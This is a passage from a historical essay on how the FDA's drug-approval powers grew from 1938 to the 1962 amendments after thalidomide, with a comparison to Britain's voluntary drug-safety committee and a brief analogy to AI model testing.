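- The chemistry part described the ingredients, the manufacturing process, and how the company kept every batch pure and identical.
- The pharmacology part reported animal tests. Researchers usually gave single doses of different sizes to rats, mice or dogs to find the dose that killed half of them, and then gave smaller doses over a long period to see what damage they did.
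- The clinical part contained reports from doctors who had tried the drug on patients.

A chemist, a pharmacologist and a physician each reviewed one part. The pharmacologist worked in a different bureau and building, and Kelsey recalls that "we were not much of a team".

If the FDA did not object to a new drug application within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. *New Rules for New Drugs* therefore describes the system as premarket notification, in contrast to the premarket approval that replaced it in 1962. FDA staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, and Kelsey had heard of one case in which reviewers missed the deadline.

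In practice reviewers had more power than this suggests. Any one of the three could hold up a drug by having the FDA write to the company that its application was incomplete and list what was missing. The company then had to collect more data and resubmit, and reviewers could find new gaps in the new submission. Unlike a formal refusal, such a letter required no hearing and gave the company nothing to appeal in court. A persistent reviewer could therefore keep a drug off the market for longer than the 180 days the Act allowed. The main restraint was professional custom. Reviewers had to be specific, and Kelsey thought it unsporting to ignore an application for two months and then send a letter at the last minute.

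### Prescription-only drugs

The 1938 Act required adequate directions for use on a drug's label, but it did not create a class of prescription-only drugs. Within two months after the Act passed, according to FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, officials began to identify drugs, including the sulfa drugs, that no label could make safe for self-treatment. In December 1938 the agency issued a regulation that exempted potent drugs from the directions requirement if their labels restricted them to prescription use.

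In *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*, James Hoge, a lawyer for the makers of proprietary medicines, explained how the regulation was supposed to bind pharmacists. If a pharmacist sold such a drug without a prescription, it lost its exemption. The bottle then lacked the directions that the Act required, so it was misbranded and the pharmacist was liable. Hoge was unsure that this argument would hold up in court, but he accepted that the Act let the agency set the terms of exemptions, within reason. Officials then decided drug by drug which products needed a prescription, as Mead notes in an overview of nonprescription drugs.

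Drawing on the FDA's administrative records, the historian Harry Marks argues in *Revisiting 'The origins of compulsory drug prescriptions'* (1995) that industry initiated the 1938 labeling rules and the FDA agreed to them. His findings count against reading the rules as bureaucratic entrepreneurship, though they look like a clear example of it. In his account, the agency spent the next decade trying to stop companies from abusing the prescription label. One step was a 1948 definition of a prescription refill, which an interviewer of the former commissioner George Larrick described as changing "the whole prescription policy" (Larrick, 1968).

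The Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951 defined prescription drugs in statute. The definition covered certain habit-forming drugs, drugs too dangerous for self-medication, and new drugs whose applications limited them to prescription sale. The amendment also banned refills without the prescriber's authorization. Marks says that manufacturers persuaded Congress to adopt their version of the rules. The FDA had run a prescription system for almost thirteen years before Congress defined one, but organized interests played a large part in both the system's beginning and its final form.

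### Judging efficacy as part of safety

The 1938 clause covered only safety, but Lehnhard notes that the FDA considered effectiveness when it judged safety. The argument for doing so is strongest for grave diseases, where a harmless but useless remedy can kill, as Banbar had shown. Junod reports in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that officials kept many worthless cancer and diabetes products off the market by ruling them "unsafe".

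Officials then extended this reasoning to drugs in general. Most useful drugs do some harm, so a reviewer deciding whether one is safe has to ask how it benefits the patient. According to Reason, the FDA created a test that compared a drug's benefits with its harms for a given dose and course of treatment. Reviewers could also ask whether the drug did better than a placebo or an existing treatment. Opponents replied that the statute did not cover efficacy, which was for doctors to judge in each case.

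The opponents had a reasonable argument from the text, because Congress could pass a law when it wanted the FDA to check that a product would work, as it did for insulin in 1941. The FDA's reading was also reasonable for a toxic drug, since it is hard to see what else "safe" could mean there. Its reading was weakest for a mild product that neither harmed nor helped anyone.

### New powers over insulin and antibiotics

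The insulin law of December 1941 required the FDA to test every batch of insulin for identity, strength, quality and purity, and to certify it before sale. In 1943 the War Production Board asked the FDA to test each batch of penicillin made for the armed forces, and in 1945, shortly before civilians could buy the drug, Congress made certification compulsory. Congress extended the requirement to streptomycin in 1947 and to several more antibiotics in 1949.

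These laws covered only a few products, but they gave the FDA stricter gatekeeping power than the 1938 clause did, because a company could not sell a batch just by waiting out a deadline. Lehnhard's history does not connect any of them with a mass poisoning. The penicillin case is the best evidence from these years for the reputation explanation. Another part of the government chose the FDA for a difficult technical job, and Congress made the arrangement permanent two years later.

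### Labels, factories and trials

From 1941 the FDA required labeling for prescribers on all new drugs. During the 1950s, according to Reason, it also demanded advance approval of package inserts and even the brochures companies gave to doctors. It required new applications, with clinical trials, for lower-dose versions of drugs already on the market. Junod says the 1938 Act gave the agency no authority to determine the text and layout of labels, and that officials recommended changes. But the proposed labeling was part of the application, and reviewers judged whether the drug was safe when used as labeled, so a company that ignored a recommendation could receive another letter about its incomplete file.

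The agency did less well when courts reviewed its powers. After several federal appeals courts cast doubt on its authority over goods that had completed interstate shipment, Congress confirmed that authority in 1948. The FDA chronology *Time Line* records that in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *U.S. v. Cardiff* that the Act's factory inspection clause was too vague for criminal enforcement. Congress passed a clearer clause in 1953. Both times Congress acted because of court rulings, without a disaster to prompt it.

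Officials had much less success raising the standard of clinical trials. Shortly before the Second World War, FDA scientists published advice on trial design and data analysis in the AMA's journal. The AMA's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry issued it as a report, with the disclaimer that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". Reviewers could ask for animal studies, but the Act did not require companies to complete them before testing a drug on people. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group, meaning no comparable patients who went without the drug.

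Some companies had adopted randomized trials before 1962, according to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*. Others sent the FDA very little evidence. Kelsey was "quite shocked" by some of the work she saw in 1960. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company would hand out samples and get back a doctor's letter saying something like "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." According to Junod, researchers at the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration knew more about good trials at the time than the FDA did. The conceptual power that Carpenter attributes to the agency was still small in 1960.

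The legal basis of these changes varied a great deal:

| Change | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription-only labeling | 1938 | Regulation under a power in the Act; statute from 1951 |
| Refusal of useless drugs for grave diseases | After 1938 | The FDA's reading of "safe" |
| Comparison of benefit and harm for drugs in general | By the 1950s | The FDA's reading of "safe", which critics disputed |
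| Batch certification | 1941 to 1949 | New statutes |
| Advance review of brochures | 1950s | FDA rules, backed by the threat of delay |
| Factory inspection | 1938 | Statute; a court defeat in 1952 and a new statute in 1953 |
| Standards for trial design | About 1940 | Advice that companies could ignore |

### Small staff, chloramphenicol and Henry Welch

The FDA did this with very few people. It received more than 1,200 applications in the first year of the new system and 13,000 by 1962, an average of more than 500 a year. When Kelsey arrived, twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewed them, and several worked half-time. The pay was low, many physicians disliked desk work, and drug companies hired reviewers away. In 1955 a citizens' committee of industry leaders and consumers, with a chairman from General Mills, recommended at least tripling the FDA's staff and raising its budget as much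 as fourfold (FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*). The recommendation shows that the agency was weak and that some business leaders wanted it to be stronger.

The FDA gained standing and became the main judge of new drugs partly because a rival, the American Medical Association (AMA), chose to give up that role. In the 1950s the AMA closed its drug-testing laboratory, stopped inspecting drug plants, and ended its seal of acceptance for medicines. Only products with the seal could advertise in AMA journals, so ending it brought the AMA a great deal of advertising money.

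Chloramphenicol was a widely effective antibiotic, and the FDA certified every batch. In 1952 a nationwide FDA investigation linked it to nearly 180 cases of blood disease, many of them fatal. Batch tests could not have prevented this, because the danger came from the drug itself and not from impurities. The deaths brought the FDA no important new power. Officials and hospital pharmacists started a voluntary scheme for reporting bad reactions, but it received few reports. Manufacturers had no legal duty to record and report such reactions until the 1962 law, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Chloramphenicol is a counterexample to the claim that a deadly drug is enough to produce a stronger regulator. It also fits poorly with Carpenter's argument about reputation, since the agency already had some standing and gained little from the crisis.

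The agency's moral reputation then suffered badly. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) recounts that drug prices had become a political issue by the late 1950s and that the FTC published a study of the antibiotics business in 1958. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the industry the next year. His investigators looked into Henry Welch, who ran the FDA's antibiotics division. Welch also edited two journals on antibiotics and took a share of their income from advertising and from reprints, which drug companies bought in bulk. He had made about $287,000 this way since 1953, and he resigned in 1960.

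In 1962, after the scandal, Congress extended batch certification to all antibiotics for human use. If gatekeeping power closely followed reputation, the antibiotics division should have lost some of its authority. But Kelsey's handling of thalidomide had transformed the agency's image by then, so the extension is only weak evidence against a close link between reputation and power.

### Drugs already on sale

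The government had to prove that a drug was unsafe before removing it from the market. Herschel Nachlis argues in *Pockets of weakness in strong institutions* that officials' other tools mostly changed the information doctors received, and that reliable data on side effects were expensive and hard to get. Officials also had reason to hesitate, because withdrawing a drug meant admitting they should not have let it through.

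Demand for psychiatric drugs grew quickly. Miltown, the first minor tranquilizer, went on sale in 1955, and within a year nearly one American in twenty had taken it. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the FDA devoted more regulatory effort to barbiturates and amphetamines than to all other drug problems combined, and it trained inspectors to work undercover against illegal sales.

In his 2007 outline, Carpenter titles the chapter on 1947 to 1961 "The Ambiguous Emergence of U.S. Pharmaceutical Regulation". "Ambiguous" fits the record in at least two ways. The FDA was formidable to a company with an application pending but fairly weak toward everyone else. Much of its new authority also had no clear legal status, so a company often could not tell whether it faced a legal requirement or an official's preference. Carpenter thinks this kind of uncertainty helped the agency, which could rely on what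 he calls its "ambiguous but feared image" to influence companies.

### Whether the 1938 Act is enough to explain the growth

A simpler explanation is that Congress had already granted most of this power in 1938. The Act required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", a standard that becomes stricter even without ambitious officials, because reviewers can demand each new method that toxicologists develop. On this reading, the growth of the FDA's power in the 1940s and 1950s was a delayed effect of the elixir deaths, so the growth supports the disaster explanation.

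This is probably right about toxicology and partly right about prescription drugs, where the Act provided for exemptions. It works less well for the rest, because the Act did not require officials to compare benefits with harms, read brochures before doctors saw them, or write advice on trial design. They could legally have used the same clause only to screen for poisons.

FDA officials also made little use of their power under the Act to set rules for experimental drugs. Junod says that they did not use it to regulate clinical trials until 1961. The pharmacologist Louis Lasagna told Kefauver's committee that it was "shocking" that patients received experimental drugs without any prior FDA regulation. The text of the Act cannot explain why officials stretched the meaning of "safe" for two decades but neglected a power that Congress had clearly given them. Their priorities and shortage of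 staff might explain it.

The period is therefore good evidence for bureaucratic entrepreneurship. It is weaker evidence for reputation, because a company with a drug under review would have had to cooperate even with an agency it despised. The clearest signs of esteem come from audiences that the FDA could not threaten with a veto, such as the War Production Board in 1943 and the Congresses that restored its powers in 1948 and 1953. Companies' deference seems to have depended heavily on the veto, since the FDA had much more trouble getting its way over drugs it had already let onto the market.

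## Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

### Kelsey's review

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that the German firm Chemie Grünenthal had sold since 1957. The application led to the agency's most famous refusal. It was assigned to Frances Kelsey, who had been at the FDA for about a month. Kelsey recalled that her supervisors gave her the file because they expected no problems with a sleeping pill.

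All three reviewers found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned the drug's absorption. Animals absorbed very little of it, so the large doses they survived were weak evidence that it was safe in people. Kelsey objected that the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies and did not support the company's claims. The FDA told Merrell its application was incomplete, Merrell sent more data, and the reviewers found more gaps.

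In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed a painful tingling in the arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. This was peripheral neuritis, a form of nerve damage, and it sometimes seemed permanent. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, had seen the same letter but had not mentioned it. In May she wrote to him that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage without forthrightly disclosing it. Murray thought this was slightly libelous.

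The nerve damage led the reviewers to ask about pregnancy. FDA pediatricians were then working on the safety of drugs for infants, who cannot break drugs down as adults do, and chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to very small babies. A woman who took thalidomide as a mild sedative throughout pregnancy might expose her fetus for nine months to a drug that could harm an adult's nerves in three or four. Merrell had studied the drug's use only late in pregnancy. It refused to do a fuller study but agreed to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 the company called in its clinical investigators to argue for the drug. They stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

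On November 30, 1961, Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide from the German market because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey was very surprised. She described her objections as resting "on theoretical grounds", chiefly the lack of evidence that the drug was safe, and never said that she had foreseen missing limbs. Merrell withdrew its application on March 8, 1962, and as far as Kelsey knew, it did so voluntarily.

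### American exposure

Thalidomide reached Americans without FDA approval because Merrell used the 1938 Act's exemption for research drugs to promote it. Its salesmen told doctors that the FDA was about to clear the drug, and told some that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, including at least 207 who were pregnant.

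That article attributes seventeen deformed infants to these supplies. Kelsey's figures are lower and probably more accurate, since they come from the FDA's own inquiry. Officials linked ten cases of phocomelia (severely shortened or missing limbs) to the trial tablets and at least seven to thalidomide that families had obtained abroad. She thought the count was incomplete because doctors' records were poor, some parents did not want publicity, and nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused. Worldwide, more than 10,000 babies were born with defects.

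For months the FDA did not know how widely Merrell had distributed the drug. The application named thirty or forty investigators, Merrell's first warning in December 1961 went only to them, and officials assumed that nobody else had tablets. They grew suspicious in March, when a company letter mentioned a second round of warnings. On April 6 Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a pediatric cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent six weeks in Germany and had photographs of the affected children. Five days later the FDA asked Merrell for a complete list of doctors. The company reported on July 20 that it had finished its recall, nearly eight months after the first news from Germany. The FDA had moved far faster to track down the elixir in 1937.

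### Kefauver's bill

The bill that became the 1962 law began as an attempt to lower drug prices. It came out of hearings that Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee opened in December 1959. One finding, according to a text of the time in the University of Arizona Libraries, was that prednisolone, an arthritis drug, cost 1.6 cents a tablet to make and 29.8 cents to buy, so a regular user paid $30 a month for $1.50 worth of medicine. In April 1961 Kefauver introduced S. 1552, which would have forced drug patent owners to license their patents to competitors. The bill also contained many changes to food and drug law, including a requirement that companies prove their drugs work.

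Accounts differ on who proposed the efficacy clause. Kefauver told the Senate that the FDA had not recommended his bill, although its officials later supported most of it (Congressional Record, 1962). Theodore Ellenbogen, the lawyer who drafted such bills for the FDA's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, recalled in an oral history that the department had planned new drug amendments long before Kefauver took an interest (National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen*, 1974). He says that its officials then described their ideas, including efficacy, while testifying at the price hearings, and that Kefauver put them in his own bill. He adds that Kefauver did his best at the White House to stop the department from sending Congress a rival bill. But he credits Kefauver with the proposals on generic names and on licensing drug manufacturers.

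Ellenbogen was defending his department's work and rewrote much of the transcript afterward. His interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, had reviewed the written records and suspected that Kefauver's hearings had prompted the FDA to resume its efforts. Still, the FDA had already been judging efficacy as part of safety for two decades, so its officials plausibly wanted a clear legal basis for doing so.

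The bill was then weakened at almost every stage. Kefauver's subcommittee approved it 5–3 along party lines in March 1962. The patents subcommittee held back two of the three patent clauses and suggested changes to the third. President Kennedy wrote on April 10 that he supported the bill but hoped the dispute over compulsory licensing would not delay the rest. Morton Mintz, then a reporter at The Washington Post, writes in Nieman Reports that Kefauver's opponents "gutted" the bill at a secret meeting, without Kefauver's knowledge, a few weeks before mid-July. The version the Judiciary Committee sent to the Senate on July 19 had only one patent clause, which let the Patent Office ask the department for advice. It also replaced a licensing system for drug plants with simple registration.

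"Gutted" may be too strong a word for the food and drug provisions. James Eastland, the committee's chairman, said that the July bill met every request in Kennedy's April letter except one, for special controls on barbiturates and amphetamines. Eastland was defending his own committee, but Kefauver himself told the Senate that drug manufacturers had accepted about three-fourths of the bill by the time they testified on it. The American Medical Association had supported none of it.

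### The leak and the October law

One of Kefauver's aides told the Post that an FDA medical officer had fought to keep thalidomide off the market. The first reporter offered the tip turned it down. An editor wanted an interviewer with "a capacity for outrage", so he gave it to Mintz, who had never written about drugs. The article ran on July 15, 1962, and presented Kelsey as a stubborn official who had prevented the birth of hundreds or thousands of American children without arms and legs. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls the article "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation."

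Seventeen days later, the public learned about the 2.5 million tablets at Senator Hubert Humphrey's hearing on the FDA. On August 3 Kennedy sent Eastland amendments he called "essential to strengthen S. 1552" (Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). That month he gave Kelsey the President's Award for Distinguished Federal Civilian Service. The White House had already announced that year's winners, and Kelsey says that Kefauver's group put her name forward two or three weeks before the ceremony. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a stronger bill on August 20. The House accepted the final text by 347 votes to 0 on October 4, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*, and Kennedy signed it on October 10.

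The Senate debate of August 23 shows much of what the publicity added to the bill. The committee filed its July version four days after the Post article, but Eastland said that it did not review the bill in light of thalidomide until later. The July text is therefore a fair guide to what the committee would have accepted without the story.

| Provision | Before the Post article | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
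| Proof of efficacy | In Kefauver's bill; Kennedy backed it in April | Committee revised the clause in August |
| Registration of drug plants, with inspection every two years | In the July bill | Minor changes |
| Company records and reports on experience with a drug | In the July bill, at Kennedy's request | No change |
| Government power to set generic names | In the July bill | No change |
| Standards for manufacturing | In the July bill, in a weaker form | Much stronger |
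| Immediate suspension of a dangerous drug | Not among Kennedy's April requests | In the August text; Kefauver cited thalidomide |
| Animal tests before human trials | Kefauver still planning a floor amendment in late August | In the law |
| Consent of patients in trials | Not in the bill | Added by Senator Jacob Javits at the last minute |
| Compulsory licensing of patents | Removed by the committee | Not restored |

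In August, the committee also reworked the section on positive approval. Eastland described only the result, so the debate does not show how much of that change depended on thalidomide.

The pattern differed from 1938, when the premarket clause reached Congress only after the deaths. The efficacy requirement, the biggest change for the drug industry in 1962, had been before Congress for more than a year and had nothing to do with birth defects. This fits the prediction that a law will contain what officials and their allies already wanted. The additions that responded to thalidomide mostly concerned experiments on people. Even the worst publicity the drug industry had ever had did not bring back the price controls. In August Kefauver proposed a milder licensing rule, for drugs that manufacturers sold to druggists at more than five times the cost of production and research, and Congress left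 it out too. Organized interests lost on safety and efficacy but won on pricing, which they cared about most.

### What the law changed

Under the 1962 law the FDA could refuse a new drug if there was "a lack of substantial evidence" that it would do what its maker claimed. The wording was a compromise. Eastland explained that the majority of experts had often been wrong when they first condemned a new drug, so the committee did not want majority opinion to decide. Instead, a company had to produce investigations of a certain kind and quality, conducted by qualified experts. Good trials, or the lack of them, could therefore outweigh the opinions of specialists and doctors. Kefauver pointed out that makers of drugs for hogs and other animals had needed to show efficacy since 1913.

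The law also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not act by a deadline. The FDA now had 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing, and no drug could go on sale until the agency approved it. Reviewers had already been able to delay a drug by calling its file incomplete, so the change was smaller in practice than on paper. Its main effect was that a drug now stayed off the market if the agency did nothing. Kefauver listed drugs that the FDA had cleared and then had to withdraw because of side effects such as cataracts and blood disorders, and he blamed the old deadline for their clearance.

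The change with the widest reach was probably the control of human trials. Until then a company could start giving a new drug to patients without telling the FDA. Under the new law and the rules that the agency issued in 1963, it first had to submit:

- information on the drug's chemistry
- results of animal studies, with the amount depending on the kind of trial it planned
- a description of the trial, including who would run it and what sort of patients would take part.

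The company then had to report to the FDA at least once a year, and immediately if alarming side effects appeared. Investigators had to promise to keep good records and obtain patients' consent. These rules gave the FDA a second opportunity to refuse a drug, years before the decision on whether it could be sold, when a company has much less money invested and a refusal attracts no attention.

Some of this power came from the 1938 Act, but the FDA had left it largely unused. As Eastland told the Senate, the agency had issued its own new rules for research drugs shortly before Congress acted.

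The law also strengthened the FDA where it had been weakest, over drugs already on the market. In a dispute over withdrawing a drug, the manufacturer now had to show that the drug was safe. The agency could also withdraw a drug if new evidence left its efficacy unsupported. According to an FDA summary, it also had to evaluate the efficacy of the drugs it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Companies had two years before the efficacy test applied to their existing claims. The law exempted old remedies that had never gone through the new-drug process from this test, repeating the exemption of 1938.

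### Phased trials and the courts

Kelsey became head of the branch that reviewed plans for human trials. She started with twelve or thirteen physicians and two or three hundred plans, and by the mid-1970s companies and doctors were sending in six to nine hundred a year. The branch checked some investigators' results against their patients' records, found serious discrepancies, and developed a procedure for barring the worst offenders from receiving experimental drugs. But the FDA's control was far from complete, and after thalidomide another company distributed a drug called DMSO to large numbers of doctors and told the agency only afterward.

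Congress had said nothing about dividing trials into phases, but FDA officials made the three-phase sequence a requirement in the years after 1962. The sequence fits the new rules, under which the evidence a company needs depends on what it wants to do next. A small first trial in healthy people, for example, requires less animal data than a large one in patients. Ethics committees for drug trials came about more accidentally, after a local disaster. Contractors who ran drug studies also collected blood plasma carelessly, causing a hepatitis outbreak in prisons that killed several people. A board in Alabama then recommended independent review of prison research, and the FDA adapted a system that the National Institutes of Health already used for its grants, applying it well beyond prisons.

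Courts mostly sided with the FDA, and Asterisk describes a string of legal victories that gave the agency more authority and autonomy. In 1973, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* that the FDA could define by regulation what counted as an adequate and well-controlled investigation, and could withdraw a drug without a hearing if its maker had plainly failed to produce one. By then, the efficacy clause required drugmakers to run the kind of trial that FDA officials described.

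*US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* reports that the average number of new drug compounds fell from 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the decade after. Critics blamed the law for lost medicines. Some of the missing drugs may not have worked, but the averages alone cannot show how many.

### What moved Congress

In October 1962, TIME attributed the law to national shock over thalidomide and "panic" that the same thing might happen in the United States, and gave little credit to Kefauver's three-year investigation. The timing supports this only in part, because the foreign disaster did not move Congress until somebody connected it to Americans. Doctors and legislators knew about the European children well before July. Taussig addressed the American College of Physicians in April and also testified, with Kelsey in the audience, to the House committee that was considering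 changes to the drug laws. With all this on the record, senators still weakened the bill a few weeks before the Post article.

The article made that connection through Kelsey, and the Humphrey hearing made it through the tablets. Kelsey thought the tablets mattered more, and called the news of the drug's wide distribution "the entree" to getting the amendments approved. The late additions on animal tests and patients' consent support her view, since both concern how Merrell had handed out the drug. But the two stories broke within three weeks of each other, with no vote in between to show the effect of the first alone.

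Carpenter's account gives more weight to Kelsey's competence. She and her colleagues asked the right question about pregnancy months before anyone at the FDA knew the answer, but it is less clear whether this shows that the agency as a whole was competent. In 1960 the FDA approved Enovid, the first birth control pill, when only 132 women had taken it continuously for a year or more. Taussig was convinced that the American system would normally have let thalidomide through. After the Post article, FDA employees began telling Mintz that their superiors rushed drugs to approval on inadequate evidence. Kefauver praised Kelsey's "heroic efforts" in a Senate speech, but in the same speech he criticized the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, for failing to look properly into Henry Welch's income from drug companies. The praise in August 1962 centered on Kelsey, and the agency got much of its credit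 through her.

It also matters who arranged the publicity. In Reason, Keith Whittington writes that the FDA "was able to exploit that success" to win new powers. But the people who tipped off the Post and nominated Kelsey for the medal worked for Kefauver, and the only FDA involvement Asterisk reports is that Mintz confirmed the details with the agency. Carpenter allows for this by referring to the agency and its allies in Congress. Kefauver was an awkward ally, though, who had exposed the Welch scandal and, if Ellenbogen is right, blocked the department's own bill. The events of July 1962 are a weaker example of bureaucratic entrepreneurship than the Wallace report of 1937, because a senator was using the agency's success to rescue legislation that he wanted for partly different reasons.

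### Without the article, and without the refusal

McFadyen judges that Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide. That seems right for 1962. Little time remained before the Congress ended, the bill's sponsor had lost control of it in committee, and a House bill that the FDA had recommended in May was still at the hearing stage in late August. A law was more likely over the next few years, because the July text was already on the Senate calendar, the administration wanted a law, and the industry had accepted most of the text. Without the article, Congress might well have passed something similar in 1963 or 1964, with an efficacy clause, plant registration and better records, but with weaker manufacturing standards and no consent rule. The thalidomide story might also have come out another way, since FDA inspectors were visiting more than a thousand doctors to ask about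 the tablets.

Suppose that Kelsey had not refused Merrell's application and another reviewer had let it take effect in November 1960. Merrell had hoped to start selling thalidomide in time for Christmas, so the drug would have been on open sale in the United States for a year before it was withdrawn in Germany. Thousands of American children might have been born with defects. Public alarm would have been far greater, and Congress would almost certainly have passed a drug safety law. The disaster explanation can therefore account for such a law without Kelsey's refusal.

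Frances Kelsey's role matters more in explaining who received the power. If the FDA had cleared thalidomide, it would have faced hearings on its own failure two years after the Welch scandal. Congress might still have given the new authority to the FDA, the only agency that reviewed new drugs, but perhaps with new leadership, outside panels to check its decisions, or less room to define what counted as evidence. The discretion Congress granted is easier to explain if legislators believed the agency had just used its existing discretion well.

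The refusal probably also changed how reviewers behaved. Henry Miller argues in Issues in Science and Technology that approving a harmful drug can end an official's career, while delaying a useful one usually goes unnoticed. He thinks this is the real motive behind much of what Carpenter calls concern for reputation. Kelsey's medal strengthened the incentive for caution by showing that a reviewer could become a national hero for refusing a drug. But Miller's argument is less convincing as an explanation of her own refusal. In 1960 and 1961 the company was calling her repeatedly, the drug was selling well in Europe, and she had no reason to expect that anyone outside the FDA would ever hear about the case.

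## The same drug in Britain and West Germany

Companies sold thalidomide in Britain and West Germany for more than three years, so both countries suffered the disaster that the United States largely escaped. Estimates of the number of victims vary, partly because many babies died soon after birth, but the usual figures are about 5,000 affected births in West Germany and about 2,000 in Britain. The United States, with more than three times the population of either, had at least seventeen known cases.

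The size of the disaster did not determine how fast each country introduced compulsory approval. The United States, where the disaster was smallest, acted first, and West Germany, where it was largest, acted last. Congress required positive approval in October 1962, Britain began compulsory licensing in 1971, and West Germany followed in 1978.

| | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1958 | Distillers starts selling thalidomide (1958) | First ministry draft of a drug law (1956); Grünenthal starts selling thalidomide (1957) |
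| 1961 | Distillers withdraws the drug (December) | Drug law passes (May) and takes effect (August); Grünenthal withdraws the drug (November) |
| 1962 to 1964 | Expert sub-committee starts work (August 1962); government accepts a voluntary scheme (April 1963); Dunlop's committee starts work (January 1964) | Amendment on drug testing (1964) |
| 1965 to 1970 | Medicines Act (1968) | European directive requires approval before sale (1965); criminal trial of Grünenthal staff (1968 to 1970) |
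| 1971 to 1978 | Licensing starts (September 1971) | Federal guideline on drug testing (1971); new drug law (1976), in force from 1978 |

### Britain chooses a voluntary scheme

Before thalidomide, a British company could put most new drugs on sale without showing its test results to anyone. According to Social Audit, a British campaign group, the Labour politician Richard Crossman said in 1963 that Parliament and the public had suddenly realized this. The government never held a public inquiry into the disaster.

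In July 1962 Enoch Powell, the Conservative Minister of Health, told the House of Commons that he would seek advice on the testing of new drugs. The advice came from a sub-committee of eight, mostly doctors and professors, under the physician Lord Cohen of Birkenhead. Its interim report was printed in Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament. Thalidomide had been withdrawn less than a year earlier, but the sub-committee judged that manufacturers as a whole tested their drugs effectively, within the limits of existing knowledge. It "firmly rejected" moving the laboratory tests to a central authority. That position was still compatible with approval regulation, since American companies also did their own testing. The sub-committee wanted an expert body to review the evidence on a drug's toxicity before trials in patients.

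In March 1963, Sir Thomas Moore put a stronger proposal to Parliament, pressing Powell to ban companies from selling new drugs without first getting an advisory committee's authority (Hansard, 1963). Powell said he was waiting for further advice. In the final report, most of the sub-committee recommended a voluntary scheme. Two members, the pharmacists Sir Hugh Linstead and J. B. Grosset, dissented and asked for a change in the law.

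The government sided with the majority. In its statement of April 4, in Hansard (1963), it promised to continue a review of drug law "with a view to legislation" but said that a statute on such a large subject would take time and that drug safety should not wait for it. The industry and the medical profession had already promised to cooperate.

### How Dunlop's committee worked

Powell invited Sir Derrick Dunlop, a well-known Edinburgh physician, to chair the new Committee on Safety of Drugs. The first three members, named in Hansard (1963), were the medical professors A. C. Frazer, R. B. Hunter and L. J. Witts. The Spectator's *Living with Drugs* describes the members as unpaid practising physicians and other experts. A small professional staff supported them.

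Before a company tried a new drug on patients, it submitted its toxicity tests to the committee, which advised on whether they were adequate. Before general sale, the company submitted the results of its clinical trials. The committee also collected doctors' reports, sent in on yellow cards, of harm from drugs already in use. It had no mandate to judge efficacy, so its remit was closer to the FDA's under the 1938 Act than under the 1962 law.

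Companies had no legal duty to submit anything, just as AI developers today have no legal duty to submit their models to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. But the industry's two trade associations promised that their members would always seek the committee's advice on new drugs and would not test or sell a drug against that advice.

Companies had several reasons to keep this promise. They did not want to sell the next thalidomide, and a committee of eminent doctors offered some protection against blame. The scheme was also quick and informal. The Spectator (1970) reported that the companies, the committee and its assessors all preferred it that way, and that it cost a fraction of what the Americans spent on the FDA. The government's review of drug law must have mattered too, because a company that openly defied the committee would have given ministers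 a strong argument for making the scheme compulsory.

The committee could not fine a company or seize a drug. Its main sanction was to warn doctors about a product. That was probably a serious threat, because most patients got their medicines through the National Health Service and a new drug could sell only if doctors chose to prescribe it.

Compliance seems to have been excellent. The committee received 791 new submissions in 1968 and 848 in 1969, according to the minister Sir Keith Joseph in Hansard (1972). Joseph said that over the previous five years the committee and its statutory successor had recommended restrictions on sale, warnings on labels, and changes in the conditions for which doctors should use a drug, and that companies had carried out every recommendation. Neither committee had recommended completely withdrawing any product referred to it, although companies withdrew a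 number of drugs themselves after informal talks with the staff.

Perfect compliance could mean that companies respected the committee's judgment, or that the committee asked only for what companies would accept. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without a case in which following the committee's advice would have meant a company losing a major product.

### From advice to licensing

Labour won the election of October 1964, and Kenneth Robinson became Minister of Health. He presented the Medicines Bill to the Commons in 1968, in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Medicines Bill*. Under the bill, a company needed a clinical trial certificate before testing a new drug on patients and a product licence before selling it. Dunlop's committee already advised at both stages. Manufacturers and wholesalers also needed licences. Products already on the market received "licences of right", which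 brought them under the system gradually.

The bill added a limited test of efficacy. The authorities would ask whether the evidence supported the uses a company proposed and whether the benefit justified the side effects. They would not ask whether the drug was better than its competitors, and they could not refuse a licence because of price.

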